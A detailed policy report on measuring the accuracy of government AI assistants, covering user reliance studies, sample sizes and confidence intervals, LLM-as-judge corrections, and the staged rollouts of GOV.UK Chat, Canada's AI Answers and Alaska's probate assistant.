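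Links help people who open them. In interviews for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants answered questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. They gave the right answer 11 times when ChatGPT's was wrong, and in seven of those cases they had checked a source. But in four of the 30 cases where participants checked sources, they still gave ChatGPT's wrong answer.

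Getting people to open the links is harder. Yazan and colleagues found that the chatbot had linked to only 1% of the ordinary web pages their participants visited. Participants did the rest of their checking in other ways, such as by using the search button beside each question.

Citations work better when checking is the user's job. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people who review cases that a court may decide because one side never responded. When the assistant cited its evidence, reviewers were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took 24% to 34% less time. A parent asking about Child Benefit has no duty to check the answer and no practice at checking. Until an agency has measured how often its own users open links and correct errors, it should calculate losses as though the warning and the links weren't there.

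### Can people use right answers?

The calculation so far assumes that a right answer always helps, but the caseworkers often ignored good suggestions. On hard questions, they were only 68% accurate even when the chatbot's suggestion was right. Once the chatbot was about 80% accurate, further improvements helped the caseworkers progressively less, which Gosciak and colleagues call an underreliance plateau.

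Among the public, the gap can be much wider. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to name the conditions that might be responsible and decide what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or health websites.

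When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, significantly worse than the control group. On their own, the models chose the right next step in 56.3% of cases, while people using them did so in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group.

Errors arose at two points. First, models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 69% of conversations, partly because people left out details they didn't know were important. In 16 of the 30 transcripts the researchers read closely, the first message was incomplete, and only seven of those 16 people supplied more later. Second, even when a model did mention a relevant condition, people often didn't include it in their answer. The models typically suggested two or three possibilities, most of them wrong, and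 users were poor at choosing between them.

The models date from 2024, and newer ones are better at medicine and may be better at asking for missing details. Questions about official rules are often simpler than a diagnosis. But the same causes apply to an agency's assistant. A parent who doesn't know that pension contributions reduce the income that counts won't mention them, and an answer that lists three possible cases leaves the parent to choose the right one.

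Standard tests would not have revealed the problem. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on relevant medical exam questions while people using it scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, much more often than real people did, and their results barely predicted which situations real people would find hard. An agency therefore has to test its assistant with real users, and score what they conclude as well as what the assistant wrote.

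The loss calculation can include this effect by counting an unused right answer as no answer. If people fail to use three in ten right answers, the assistant's loss in the illustration rises from 188 units to 212. The phone line's loss rises by only 5 to 9 units, because it gives fewer right answers. Clearer writing can therefore reduce the loss without changing accuracy.

### Is it enough to beat the baseline?

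If agents are 56% accurate, the public loses 162 units for every 100 people with a question while the assistant in the illustration is held back. That loss continues for as long as an agency waits for near-perfection, and hardly anyone protests, because people who are stuck in a phone queue or misled by an agent don't know that something better was available. This is the best argument for launching an assistant as soon as it beats the baseline. The same standard can also count against an official assistant. When the Office of the Auditor General of Canada tried six tax questions, the tax agency's chatbot answered two accurately and publicly available AI tools answered five. Six questions are too few to prove much, but they show that an official assistant might do worse than publicly available tools.

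Under this standard, the worse the existing service is, the less accurate its replacement has to be. An assistant would need only about 60% accuracy to match a phone line that answered 80 of 100 callers and was wrong 44% of the time, yet few people would want a government to publish such an assistant. Beating the phone line also doesn't make an assistant the best available option. In the illustration, the same assistant with a stricter confidence threshold loses 87 units instead of 188. An agency that stopped at "better than the phone" would give up that improvement, which needs no new model and no long delay.

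Others hold that official guidance must be nearly perfect, whatever people would use instead. Alaska's court system took this view of its assistant for people dealing with a relative's estate. The argument is that a government makes the rules, penalises people who break them and asks the public to rely on what it publishes. Canada's Taxpayer Bill of Rights promises "complete, accurate, clear, and timely information", and it is little comfort to a person who receives a wrong answer that a chatbot would have been wrong more often. The experiments strengthen this argument, because they found that people can barely tell wrong answers from right ones and that warnings do little to protect them.

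But the same promise includes the word "timely", and a caller who never reaches an agent hasn't received any information. Requiring near-perfect accuracy for every question also means applying the same standard to an office's opening hours as to an appeal deadline. An agency can meet that standard by answering almost nothing, which sends people to sources that no one holds to it. The argument for near-perfect accuracy is strongest for severe errors, because requiring an assistant only to match a poor phone line would permit far too many of them. For these errors, Chow's rule already requires accuracy above 99%.

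Gosciak and colleagues suggest that caseworkers should perhaps not use a chatbot at all for the most consequential questions, such as those about eligibility. That would prevent some serious errors, but where those questions are also hard, caseworkers would lose the chatbot's correct suggestions, which tripled their accuracy on hard questions. A strict confidence threshold would keep some of that benefit.

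An agency that measures either standard by averages can also miss much higher costs for some users. Suppose a fifth of an assistant's users get wrong answers 20% of the time and act on 70% of those wrong answers, while everyone else gets wrong answers 7.5% of the time and acts on 20% of them. Overall accuracy is still 90%, and people still act on 40% of wrong answers, as in the illustration. But the average cost per answer is 7 units for the first group and 0.75 for everyone else.

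Errors could plausibly harm some groups more than others. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who knew more about chatbots did better when the chatbot was wrong, and older participants tended to know slightly less. Errors can also be more frequent for some groups, as when general chatbots answered voting questions less completely and accurately in Spanish than in English.

The usual reply is that holding back the assistant would hurt everyone else. If the phone line is 56% accurate for all callers, and each group is as likely to act on an agent's mistakes as on the assistant's, the vulnerable fifth would lose about 5.6 units each by phone and 6.3 with the assistant. Everyone else would lose about 2.1 units each by phone and 0.8 with the assistant. Cancelling the launch would therefore spare the vulnerable group a loss of about 0.7 units each, but deny a gain of about 1.3 units each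 to four times as many people.

That reply is valid but incomplete, because an agency rarely has to choose between launching for everyone and launching for no one. In this example, reducing the vulnerable group's error rate from 20% to just under 18% would leave them no worse off than with the phone line. An agency can't see how readily a particular user trusts an answer, but it can set a separate minimum accuracy for each language, based on what speakers of that language would otherwise use, and include older people and inexperienced chatbot users in its tests.

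## How many answers must be checked to show that the floor is met?

An agency can mark only a sample of its assistant's answers, and the error rate in that sample may be lower than the assistant's true rate. If an assistant is wrong 5% of the time, about a quarter of random samples of 100 answers will contain three or fewer errors. A confidence interval is the range of true rates compatible with the sample. The usual level is 95%, which means that the method produces a range containing the true rate for about 95% of samples. For three errors in 100 answers, the 95% interval runs from 1.0% to 8.5%, so the sample is compatible with an accuracy anywhere from 91.5% to 99.0%.

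### The intervals behind published figures

The Government Digital Service's 90% accuracy figure has a fairly narrow interval if it comes from the 1,338 in-scope answers that the service reviewed in its app pilot. Canada's 96.7% comes from the 1,155 answers that the Canada.ca Experience Office sampled in its third trial. The last two rows cover the six tax questions that Canada's auditors asked the tax agency's chatbot and public AI tools.

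| Assistant | Answers marked | Observed accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOV.UK Chat | 1,338 | 90% | 88.3% to 91.5% |
| AI Answers | 1,155 | 96.7% | 95.5% to 97.6% |
| Canadian tax chatbot | 6 | 33% | 4% to 78% |
| Public AI tools | 6 | 83% | 36% to 99.6% |

The difference between the chatbot's two right answers out of six and the public tools' five is not statistically significant. Even if they differed on only three questions, the fewest possible, and the public tools did better on all three, the gap could be due to chance. When two equally accurate systems differ on three questions, one of them does better on all three a quarter of the time, as often as three coin tosses all land the same way up.

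The textbook formula for the interval is:

accuracy ± 1.96 × √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) ÷ number of answers)

Because of the square root, an agency has to mark four times as many answers to halve the interval's width. The formula works well for the two large samples but badly for small ones. If an assistant gets 20 out of 20 right, the formula gives an interval of 100% to 100%. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of small tests and found that with 100 questions, the formula's "95%" intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, which most statistical software includes. The table uses Wilson intervals for the two large samples. For the six-question tests, it uses exact Clopper-Pearson intervals, which tend to be too wide rather than too narrow.

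All these intervals account only for chance variation in which answers were sampled. They assume that the agency picked the answers at random and marked them correctly. A biased sample of 10,000 answers would give a very narrow interval around the wrong number.

### Testing against a floor

An agency can show that an assistant meets its floor only if the lower end of the interval is above the floor. A score of 90% on 1,338 answers would show that an assistant meets a floor of 88%, but not one of 90%. The assistant therefore has to be better than its floor for the agency to have a good chance of showing that the floor is met, and the better it is, the fewer answers the agency must mark.

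The agency has to limit two risks. A false pass happens when an assistant below the floor gets through by luck. The opposite mistake is to fail an assistant that is good enough, and the chance of avoiding it is called the power of the test. With a false-pass risk of 5% and a power of 80%, the number of answers needed is roughly:

n = [(1.645 × √(f × (1 − f)) + 0.84 × √(a × (1 − a))) ÷ (a − f)]²

Here f is the floor and a is the assistant's true accuracy. For a floor of 95% and a true accuracy of 97%, n is about 630, and the assistant passes if no more than 22 of the 630 answers are wrong. (A 5% false-pass risk corresponds to the lower end of a 90% interval, because only errors in one direction matter. Using a 95% interval would cut the risk to 2.5%.)

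| True accuracy | Answers needed to show at least 95% |
|---|---|
| 96% | About 2,700 |
| 97% | About 630 |
| 98% | About 250 |

A pilot gives the agency a rough estimate of the assistant's true accuracy before the full test. If the estimate is 96%, improving the assistant may well be cheaper than marking 2,700 answers. At 80% power, one in five assistants whose true accuracy is 97% will fail. The agency will be tempted to retest an assistant that fails until it passes, which would raise the false-pass risk well above 5%.

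### Rare, severe errors

Limits for severe errors are much lower, and a good assistant may make none in the whole sample. If the true rate of severe errors is p, the chance of seeing none in n answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate still compatible with a sample with no severe errors. That rate is very close to 3 ÷ n, an approximation known as the rule of three. To show that fewer than one answer in 1,000 is severely wrong, an agency needs 3,000 answers with no severe errors. For the 0.2% limit in the earlier illustration of severity tiers, it needs 1,500. The 800 Canadian answers in which experts found no harm are compatible with any rate up to 0.37%, so they wouldn't show that either limit is met.

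Even a very good assistant can fail a test that allows no severe errors. If its true rate is 0.05%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of answering 3,000 questions without a severe error. To have an 80% chance, it would need a true rate of about one in 13,000. The agency can instead plan a larger test that allows one or two severe errors. About 4,750 answers with at most one severe error, or 6,300 with at most two, also show a rate below 0.1%. The agency has to choose among these plans before it starts marking.

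A clean result is also weak evidence of how far an assistant's error rate is below the limit. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, describes a safety test of 520 prompts that produces no harmful output. A tester who initially thought true rates of 0.1% and 0.05% were equally likely would lower the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to about 43%. Kaur recommends tests that separate safe systems from unsafe ones more sharply, because adding more prompts of the same kind is inefficient.

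An agency can check fewer answers by concentrating on the subjects where severe errors occur. Suppose appeals and the right to stay in the country account for 5% of questions and practically all severe errors. An overall limit of 0.1% then equals a limit of 2% within those subjects, so 150 answers with no severe errors are enough there, instead of 3,000 across the whole service. This smaller sample is enough only if the other 95% of questions produce almost no severe errors, so the agency should still check some of them. The 150 questions must also be drawn at random from those people ask about these subjects. Deliberately tricky questions reveal faults faster, but they don't show the error rate the public experiences.

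An agency can fix a fault it knows about, such as confusing individual with household income, but its tests may have missed other kinds of error. The Good-Turing method estimates how often unseen kinds will appear by counting the kinds that have turned up exactly once. If 1,000 answers contain 12 kinds of error that each appeared once, the estimate is that about 1.2% of future answers will contain a kind not seen before. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a rule for when to stop testing. After every test, the developer recalculates an upper limit on the chance of a new kind of failure, and stops once the limit is low enough. In a trial on records of AI coding agents, this method gave tighter limits than the Good-Turing method did. An agency would have to decide what makes two errors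 the same kind, and broad categories would make the result look better than it should.

### Is the assistant at least as accurate as the call centre?

Comparing an assistant with call-centre staff requires a different test. Finding "no significant difference" isn't enough, because a small test will find no significant difference between almost any two services. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services*, a review of trials in which remote care replaced ordinary care, makes this point and adds that a study can also miss a real difference if its method isn't sensitive enough. For example, a call centre and an assistant could both score 100% if the questions are too easy.

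A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the new service. The agency sets a margin, the largest loss of accuracy it would accept. It then calculates a 90% interval for the assistant's accuracy minus the agents' accuracy. The assistant passes if the lower end of the interval is above the negative of the margin.

Both channels should get the same questions, so that neither is lucky enough to draw the easier ones. The following results are invented:

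| | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agent right | 210 | 30 |
| Agent wrong | 36 | 24 |

Agents got 80% of the 300 questions right and the assistant got 82%. The difference comes entirely from the 66 questions that one got right and the other got wrong. The standard error is √(66 − 6² ÷ 300) ÷ 300, or 2.7 percentage points, so the interval runs from 2.5 points worse to 6.5 points better. The assistant passes if the allowed margin is five points, but it hasn't been shown to be better than the agents, because the interval includes zero. If the agents and the assistant had each answered a different set of 300 questions, the interval would have been wider, from 3.3 points worse to 7.3 points better.

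The choice of margin matters more than the arithmetic. *Equivalence and noninferiority trials*, a guide to drug testing, says investigators must specify and justify the margin in advance. According to *Study Design Considerations for the Evaluation of Pancreatic Enzyme Replacement Therapy*, which discusses trials of a cystic fibrosis treatment, American drug regulators typically base the margin on the expectation that a new drug will keep at least half of the old drug's proven benefit over a placebo.

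An agency can derive its margin from the break-even error rate. In the earlier illustration, where a wrong answer did 20 times as much harm as no answer, the assistant had to be about two percentage points more accurate than a 92% accurate phone line, so a non-inferiority test would be too lenient. If a wrong answer did five times as much harm, the assistant could be about eight points less accurate than the phone line.

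Small margins need many test calls. If the two channels are equally accurate and split on 22% of questions, as in the example, a five-point margin needs about 540 questions for 80% power. At the Canadian average of 50 minutes per call, that is 450 hours of calls. The 150 calls discussed earlier would support a margin of about ten points.

The agency should also keep comparing new versions with the original baseline. If each version only has to come within five points of the one before, four updates could lose up to 20 points without failing a single test.

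### Related questions and small classes

The simple formulas assume that answers are independent, but answers in the same conversation tend to be right or wrong together. If the assistant gets a family's income wrong in its first answer, it will probably repeat the mistake in the next two. In GOV.UK Chat's web pilot, reviewers scored 1,084 answers from 419 conversations, or about 2.6 per conversation. A common correction divides the number of answers by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the average number per conversation and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.3, the 1,084 answers provide as much evidence as about 730 independent ones, and with a correlation of 1, only as much as 419.

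*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows how to estimate this correlation from the marks themselves, using clustered standard errors. The clustered error was nearly twice the simple one on a test of 250 mathematics problems in several languages, and three times the simple one on a reading test with many questions about each passage. An agency that asks the same question in English and French, or asks it ten times to check consistency, should likewise treat the results as one cluster. The software library *evalci* (2026) does the calculation, but Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered intervals are still too narrow when there are few clusters. The agency can avoid much of the problem by drawing single answers at random from a large log instead of scoring whole conversations.

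Accuracy is harder to verify for small classes of question. The second Canadian trial had about four marked answers for each of its 22 less common languages. Even if all four answers in a language are right, the true error rate could be as high as 53%, according to the exact formula for error-free samples in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*. To show 95% accuracy in any class, evaluators need at least 59 answers, all of them right. But a class that makes up 2% of traffic would contribute only about 13 answers to a random sample of 630.

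The remedy is stratified sampling, in which the agency draws a separate random sample from each class, as it does for the test set, and tests each class against its own floor. With 20 classes and 630 answers in each, experts would have to mark 12,600 answers. Even then, an assistant that was 97% accurate in every class would have an 80% chance of passing each test but only about a 1% chance of passing all 20. Raising that 1% to 80% would take about 1,400 answers per class. The agency could instead launch in whichever classes pass, but if all 20 were only just below their floors, about one would pass by luck. It makes more sense to formally test a few broad classes where errors do the most harm, and to use smaller samples elsewhere to look for obvious problems.

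### Checking the results early

A team marking 630 answers can look at the score as it goes along, but stopping as soon as the score is good enough makes a false pass more likely. If the team tests the assistant after each fifth of the sample and stops at the first pass, the false-pass risk rises from 5% to about 13%. Rerunning a failed test with a few more answers also raises this risk.

The simplest solution is to fix the number of answers in advance and decide only at the end. A sequential test lets the team decide at any point. One version keeps a running score that starts at 1. For a floor of 95% and a hoped-for accuracy of 97%, the team multiplies the score by 0.97 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.02, for each right answer and by 0.03 ÷ 0.05, or 0.6, for each wrong one. If the true accuracy is 95% or lower, the score does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%.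 The team can check the score after every answer and declare the floor met when it reaches 20.

A run of 144 right answers is enough to pass, and each wrong answer cancels out about 25 right ones. If the assistant is 97% accurate, the test takes a little over 600 answers on average, about the same as the fixed test. It finishes much sooner for a better assistant, but can take a long time for one that is only slightly above its floor. The agency should set a maximum number of answers, after which it stops the test and counts it as failed.

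Statisticians call such a score an e-process, and several teams have adapted the idea to language models. *CELEUS* (2026) combines it with a method for choosing which answers to mark, and *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) produces intervals that remain valid however often the evaluator checks them. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) also lets auditors use their findings so far to choose which groups of questions to test next. That would suit an agency that suspects a weakness in one subject but doesn't yet know where it lies.

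### When the model or the rules change

A test result applies to the version of the assistant that the agency tested and the mix of questions people asked at the time. GOV.UK Chat's developers built it so that they can swap in new models, and the official pages an assistant uses for its answers change often. Either change can make an old result irrelevant, no matter how many answers the agency checked.

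The same goes for changes in what people ask. *Bellman Language Models* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle recurring tasks, uses the rule of three to decide when it has enough conversations, and restarts the count when the mix of tasks changes. A new benefit or the start of the tax year could change an agency's mix of questions overnight.

When a page changes, the agency can rerun only the questions whose reference answers depend on that page. A new model requires a full rerun, but experts can compare old and new answers side by side and spend most of their time on those that differ in substance. Some questions should be new each time, because the old ones gradually become easier than real users' questions as engineers fix the faults that earlier tests exposed.

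### Correcting a machine's marks

Thousands of expert marks per test is a lot to ask of a department, and an LLM judge can grade 10,000 answers cheaply, but its raw score needs correcting. If experts mark a sample of the same answers, called a calibration set, the agency can estimate how often the judge passes wrong answers and fails right ones. The Rogan-Gladen formula, which comes from medical screening, uses those estimates to correct the score:

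true accuracy = (judge's pass rate + s − 1) ÷ (r + s − 1)

Here r is the share of right answers that the judge passes, and s is the share of wrong answers that it fails. Suppose the judge passes 98% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, so r is 98% and s is 60%. If it passes 92% of all answers, the corrected accuracy is (0.92 + 0.60 − 1) ÷ (0.98 + 0.60 − 1), or about 89.7%. As a check, 1,000 answers at that accuracy would include about 897 right ones and 103 wrong ones. The judge would pass 879 of the right ones and 41 of the wrong ones, for a total of 920, or 92%.

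The correction depends on how accurately the judge's error rates are estimated. If experts mark 200 random answers, only about 20 will be wrong. If the judge passes 8 of those 20, the true rate at which it passes wrong answers could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 61%. The corrected accuracy would be 92% at the lower rate and 84% at the higher one. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* therefore recommends choosing the balance of right and wrong answers in the calibration set rather than leaving it to chance. In this example, about 56 of the 200 answers should be wrong, and the agency could take these from earlier rounds of marking.

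*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) uses the same two sets of marks differently. It takes the machine judge's average over the large set and subtracts the judge's average error on the answers that experts have also marked. Say the judge passes 92% of 10,000 answers. On a further 200, it passes 186 (93%), while experts pass 180 (90%). The judge's pass rate is three points too high, so the estimate is 89%. This is below the experts' 90% because, by the judge's marks, the 200 answers were slightly better than the 10,000.

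The method gives a valid interval even if the judge is poor, but a poor judge can make the interval wider than the experts' marks alone would. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by adjusting the weight given to the machine's grades, down to zero if necessary. The following margins of error are approximate and assume the judge described above, 10,000 machine grades and 200 randomly chosen expert marks.

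| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Judge's raw score | ± 0.5 points, around a figure that is 2.3 points too high |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | ± 5.0 points |
| Experts' 200 marks alone | ± 4.2 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ± 3.4 points |
| PPI++ | ± 3.2 points |

The raw score has by far the narrowest interval, but that interval doesn't contain the true accuracy. The Rogan-Gladen correction gives a worse result here than ignoring the judge altogether. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples. They also show that for right-or-wrong marks, PPI++ with the best weight is about as precise as any method can be. In this example, it makes 200 expert marks about as informative as 340 would be without the judge. That is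 a useful gain, but an agency that wants more precision needs a better judge or more experts.

For monitoring after launch, the Rogan-Gladen correction has one advantage over prediction-powered inference, which is that it doesn't need fresh expert marks each time if the judge's error rates stay the same. Suppose the assistant's accuracy falls to 80% the following month, while the judge makes the same mistakes at the same rates. The judge would now report 86.4%. The Rogan-Gladen formula would correct this to 80%, but prediction-powered inference with last month's expert marks would give about 84%, because the judge overstates accuracy by more when there are more wrong answers for it to pass.

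If the assistant gets a new model, neither method can safely reuse the old marks, because the judge may miss more of the new model's mistakes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measures a judge's quality by r + s − 1, the denominator of the Rogan-Gladen formula, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 when it graded Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 when it graded Gemma 3 12B. At 0.09, a one-point error in the pass rate shifts the corrected accuracy by 11 points. When Fiedler used one model's calibration set for both, one comparison favoured the wrong model with high confidence. A judge's quality can also vary between subjects, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes a version of its correction that allows for this. A judge that works well on English questions about tax may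 need separate calibration for French questions about immigration.

The published figures mix expert and automatic marking. The Government Digital Service bases its 90% figure on both, without explaining how it combines them. In Canada's third trial, 174 of the 1,155 scores were automatic. If automatic marking caught no errors, the roughly 38 errors found were all among the 981 answers that experts marked. Accuracy on those answers would be 96.1%, and the lower end of the interval would drop from 95.5% to 94.7%, just below a floor of 95%.

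The judge can also change, for example when its supplier updates the model. A fall in the monthly score could then mean the assistant has got worse or the judge has become stricter. *Who Drifted* (2026) develops a sequential test to distinguish the two. A simpler precaution is to keep a few hundred old answers with their expert marks and have the judge grade them again each month. The answers stay the same, so if their grades shift by more than the judge's usual run-to-run variation, the judge has changed and needs a new calibration set.

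## What did agencies that released assistants in stages find?

In a staged rollout, an agency releases an assistant to successively larger groups and checks the results before each step. The British government released GOV.UK Chat this way, taking almost three years to go from first prototype to public launch, and Canada has published results from three trials of AI Answers. Accuracy rose in both countries, but the systems, users and questions also changed between stages, which makes the scores harder to compare.

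### GOV.UK Chat from prototype to launch

| Stage | Users | Questions | Answers reviewed | Published accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invited test, late 2023 | 1,000 invited | Not stated | Not stated | 80% |
| Web pilot, from November 2024 | 10,136 | 23,838 | 1,084 | None |
| App pilot, October 2025 | 641 | 2,670 | 1,338 | 90% |
| Soft launch, March to May 2026 | More than 7,800 | More than 15,000 | Not stated | "Same level" as the pilot |

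The Government Digital Service built its first prototype in July 2023 and tested it in five phases of about two weeks each, using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to write the answers. The first three phases were internal, and colleagues from across government tried to provoke bad responses from the system. A dozen users tried it in the fourth phase, and the team invited 1,000 people to the fifth. After experts marked a sample of answers, the agency concluded that accuracy was too low for a site like GOV.UK and kept the prototype private.

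That account included no score. In a written answer from November 2024, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the minister Lord Vallance said the 2023 answers were 80% accurate. The Government Digital Service now measures its progress from 76%, which it calls its earliest benchmark, but it does not date that figure or explain how it relates to the minister's. If the assessors applied the same standard throughout, the error rate has fallen from either 24% or 20% to 10%.

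The faults that the 2023 test exposed were more useful than the score. The assistant failed on some questions because the relevant page was too long for the model, and most of its invented answers were responses to ambiguous or inappropriate questions. The team later split pages into sections and added filters to determine which questions the assistant should answer.

The web pilot began on 7 November 2024. Government Digital Service's *We’re running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024) describes how the team put a link on selected business pages and admitted people from a waiting list. OpenAI's GPT-4o models wrote the answers by then, and specialists from the tax authority scored successive versions. Staff reviewed 1,084 answers from this pilot but published no accuracy figure for them. They also timed 99 people on five tasks each and asked 15 people to keep a diary for a week. According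 to DSIT, people found GOV.UK Chat faster and easier than browsing the site, but only comparable to using its search. People who already search GOV.UK successfully may therefore gain little from the assistant, so its errors are harder to justify for them.

Before the app pilot, the team replaced OpenAI's models with Anthropic's Claude, reordered search results to favour current pages, added the router and clarifying questions, and widened the scope from business to all topics. The team credits better models and its data scientists for the gain in accuracy. With so many changes at once, the published figures can't show how much each contributed.

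The app pilot of GOV.UK Chat was open to up to 2,000 people, and 641 joined, all on iPhones. The assistant answered 88% of in-scope questions, took 10.7 seconds on average, and was accurate 90% of the time. If the 90% covers only the questions it answered, about 79% of in-scope questions got an accurate answer.

The team accepted the 10.7-second wait in exchange for accuracy, since the newest models were more powerful but slower. It also showed 144 people answers at four different speeds, and satisfaction rose when answers came faster. Displaying each answer while the model is still writing it would help, but the team would first have to redesign the safety check, which currently reads the whole draft before the user sees any of it.

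Users' opinions hardly changed between 2023 and 2025. In the first test, nearly 70% of respondents found the answers useful and just under 65% were satisfied. In the app pilot, the figures were 73% and 64%, but apparently from only 45 responses, too few to distinguish a real improvement from chance. The surveys alone would not have revealed that the error rate had halved.

### Was there a pass mark?

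None of the Government Digital Service's accounts of the pilots gives an accuracy that GOV.UK Chat had to reach before the next stage. DSIT's October 2025 record describes the evaluation methods but gives no threshold. In March 2026 another minister, Baroness Lloyd, told Parliament that the government assesses effectiveness "through structured user testing and independent evaluation", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

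The team's decisions imply a rough minimum accuracy. The team held the assistant back when about 80% of answers were accurate and felt "confident" enough to release it at 90%. An outsider can't tell whether 85% would have been enough, or whether any particular kind of error would have stopped the release.

The Government Digital Service soft-launched GOV.UK Chat on 26 March 2026, opening it to everyone with the GOV.UK app but not publicising it. Over the next seven weeks people asked it about 300 questions a day. The agency then reported "the same level of performance" as in the pilot and announced the official launch on 14 May. The app had 563,000 registered users that week, according to Civil Service World, so the soft launch had reached about 1.4% of them.

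The Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (August 2026) still describes the assistant as experimental and gives no new accuracy figure. It reports that users found GOV.UK Chat more capable than they had expected a government chatbot to be. People who are pleasantly surprised by an assistant may be less inclined to check its answers.

### Canada's three trials

| | First trial | Second trial | Third trial |
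|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | June–July 2025 | October–November 2025 | December 2025–January 2026 |
| Questions | 1,763 | 2,866 | 3,222 |
| Answers marked | 800 or about 230 | 994 | 1,155 |
| Accuracy | 94% | 95% | 96.7% |
| "Golden" answers | 66% | 80.5% | Not stated |
| Positive feedback | 88% | 77% | 65% |

The Canada.ca Experience Office says in one passage that experts marked 800 questions in the first trial, and in another that they marked 13% of the total, or about 230. The smaller number fits better with the office's statement that experts evaluated 30% of questions across all three trials. Adding 230 to the 994 and 1,155 marked in the other two trials gives 30% of the 7,851 total, while using 800 gives 38%.

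The discrepancy matters most for rare errors. Experts found no harmful answers in the first trial, but the true rate could still be as high as 0.37% if they read 800 answers, or 1.3% if they read only 230. With 230 answers, the 95% interval around the trial's accuracy also widens from 92–95% to 90–96%.

The rise in accuracy from 94% to 95% could easily be due to chance at either sample size. The rise to 96.7% is borderline statistically significant, but the third trial also covered different subjects. Immigration made up 42% and 38% of questions in the first two trials. For the third, four departments placed invitations on pages about employment insurance, public-service pay and pensions, Indian status, flu and measles. Staff from those departments did some of the marking, and 174 of the 1,155 scores were automatic. The assistant may well have improved, but easier questions or more lenient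 marking could also explain the 96.7%.

The increase in golden answers is much stronger evidence of progress, because it is too large to be due to chance. The office's results for the third trial don't include this measure, so it is unclear whether answers kept getting more complete.

Positive feedback fell by 23 percentage points over the same period. The office attributes this to the more complex subjects in the third trial, which is plausible, though feedback had already fallen by 11 points in the second trial. People may also have disliked answers that were accurate but unhelpful, such as those that linked to a general topic page.

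Even the first trial's 94% combines results from two versions of the assistant. The trial ran for nine days in June and eleven in July, and in between the team started blocking very short questions and cut the maximum length from 400 characters to 260. The Canadian Digital Service explains that the team lowered the limit because longer questions were often confusing or contained attempts to manipulate the system. Both changes probably raised the accuracy score by removing difficult questions. People who need more than 260 characters to describe their situation still need an answer, and a trial should count them among those the assistant couldn't help.

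How the team invited people also affected how many responded. On the Contact page, 2.0% of visitors clicked a banner at the bottom of the screen, compared with 0.8% for one at the top. On the health pages, as few as 0.03% of visitors tried the assistant. The office thinks people turn to AI after scanning the page. If so, a bottom banner attracts more of the people who didn't find what they needed on the page, and their questions may be harder than average. Moving a banner could therefore change the measured accuracy even if the assistant stayed the same.

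The trials also improved the website. While marking answers, each partner department found problems with its own pages, including missing information and instructions that weren't in plain language. People who never use the assistant also benefit from those corrections.

The Canadian team also tested ChatGPT on a standard set of questions that people often ask on Canada.ca, and told the Canada School of Public Service that ChatGPT scored about 56%. This result supports launching AI Answers if it took the same test, was marked the same way, and did much better. As of July 2026, Canada.ca still expected AI Answers to launch by the end of March 2027.

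### Alaska's probate assistant

The Alaska Court System limited its assistant, the Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA), to questions about probate, the process in which a court authorises someone to distribute a dead person's property. It released AVA in January 2026 after a series of delays, according to Court Leader's Advantage (2026), a podcast for court managers.

The developers tested AVA with 91 questions that court users might ask. Team members recorded each answer and judged its accuracy and clarity, and the supplier, LawDroid, then refined the system. The Cyberjustice Laboratory's *AI as a Gateway to Justice* reports that AVA inferred incorrect legal principles in some early test answers. In response, the legal team vetted all the material AVA could use. After several rounds, the team cut the list to 15 questions for continued quality control.

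Fifteen questions can show that an update has broken something, but they are far too few to establish accuracy. Even if AVA answers all 15 correctly, its true error rate could be as high as 18%. A perfect score on all 91 questions would lower that limit to about 3%, but only if the questions were new to the system. They were not new, because the developers had already used them to improve it.

Court Leader's Advantage links to both lists of questions but gives no score for either. The Alaska Court System's *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)* warns users that AVA may make mistakes and asks them to check the linked pages. The court system keeps transcripts and says it may have outside organisations audit the answers and publish a report. An audit of a few hundred randomly chosen transcripts would reveal far more than the original tests did.

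AVA's narrow scope is still a sensible way to limit risk. Probate in one state is a small enough subject that lawyers can vet every source, which nobody could do for the 80,000 pages of guidance behind GOV.UK Chat. An agency can expand a release by adding subjects as well as users, and can check each new subject before it goes live.

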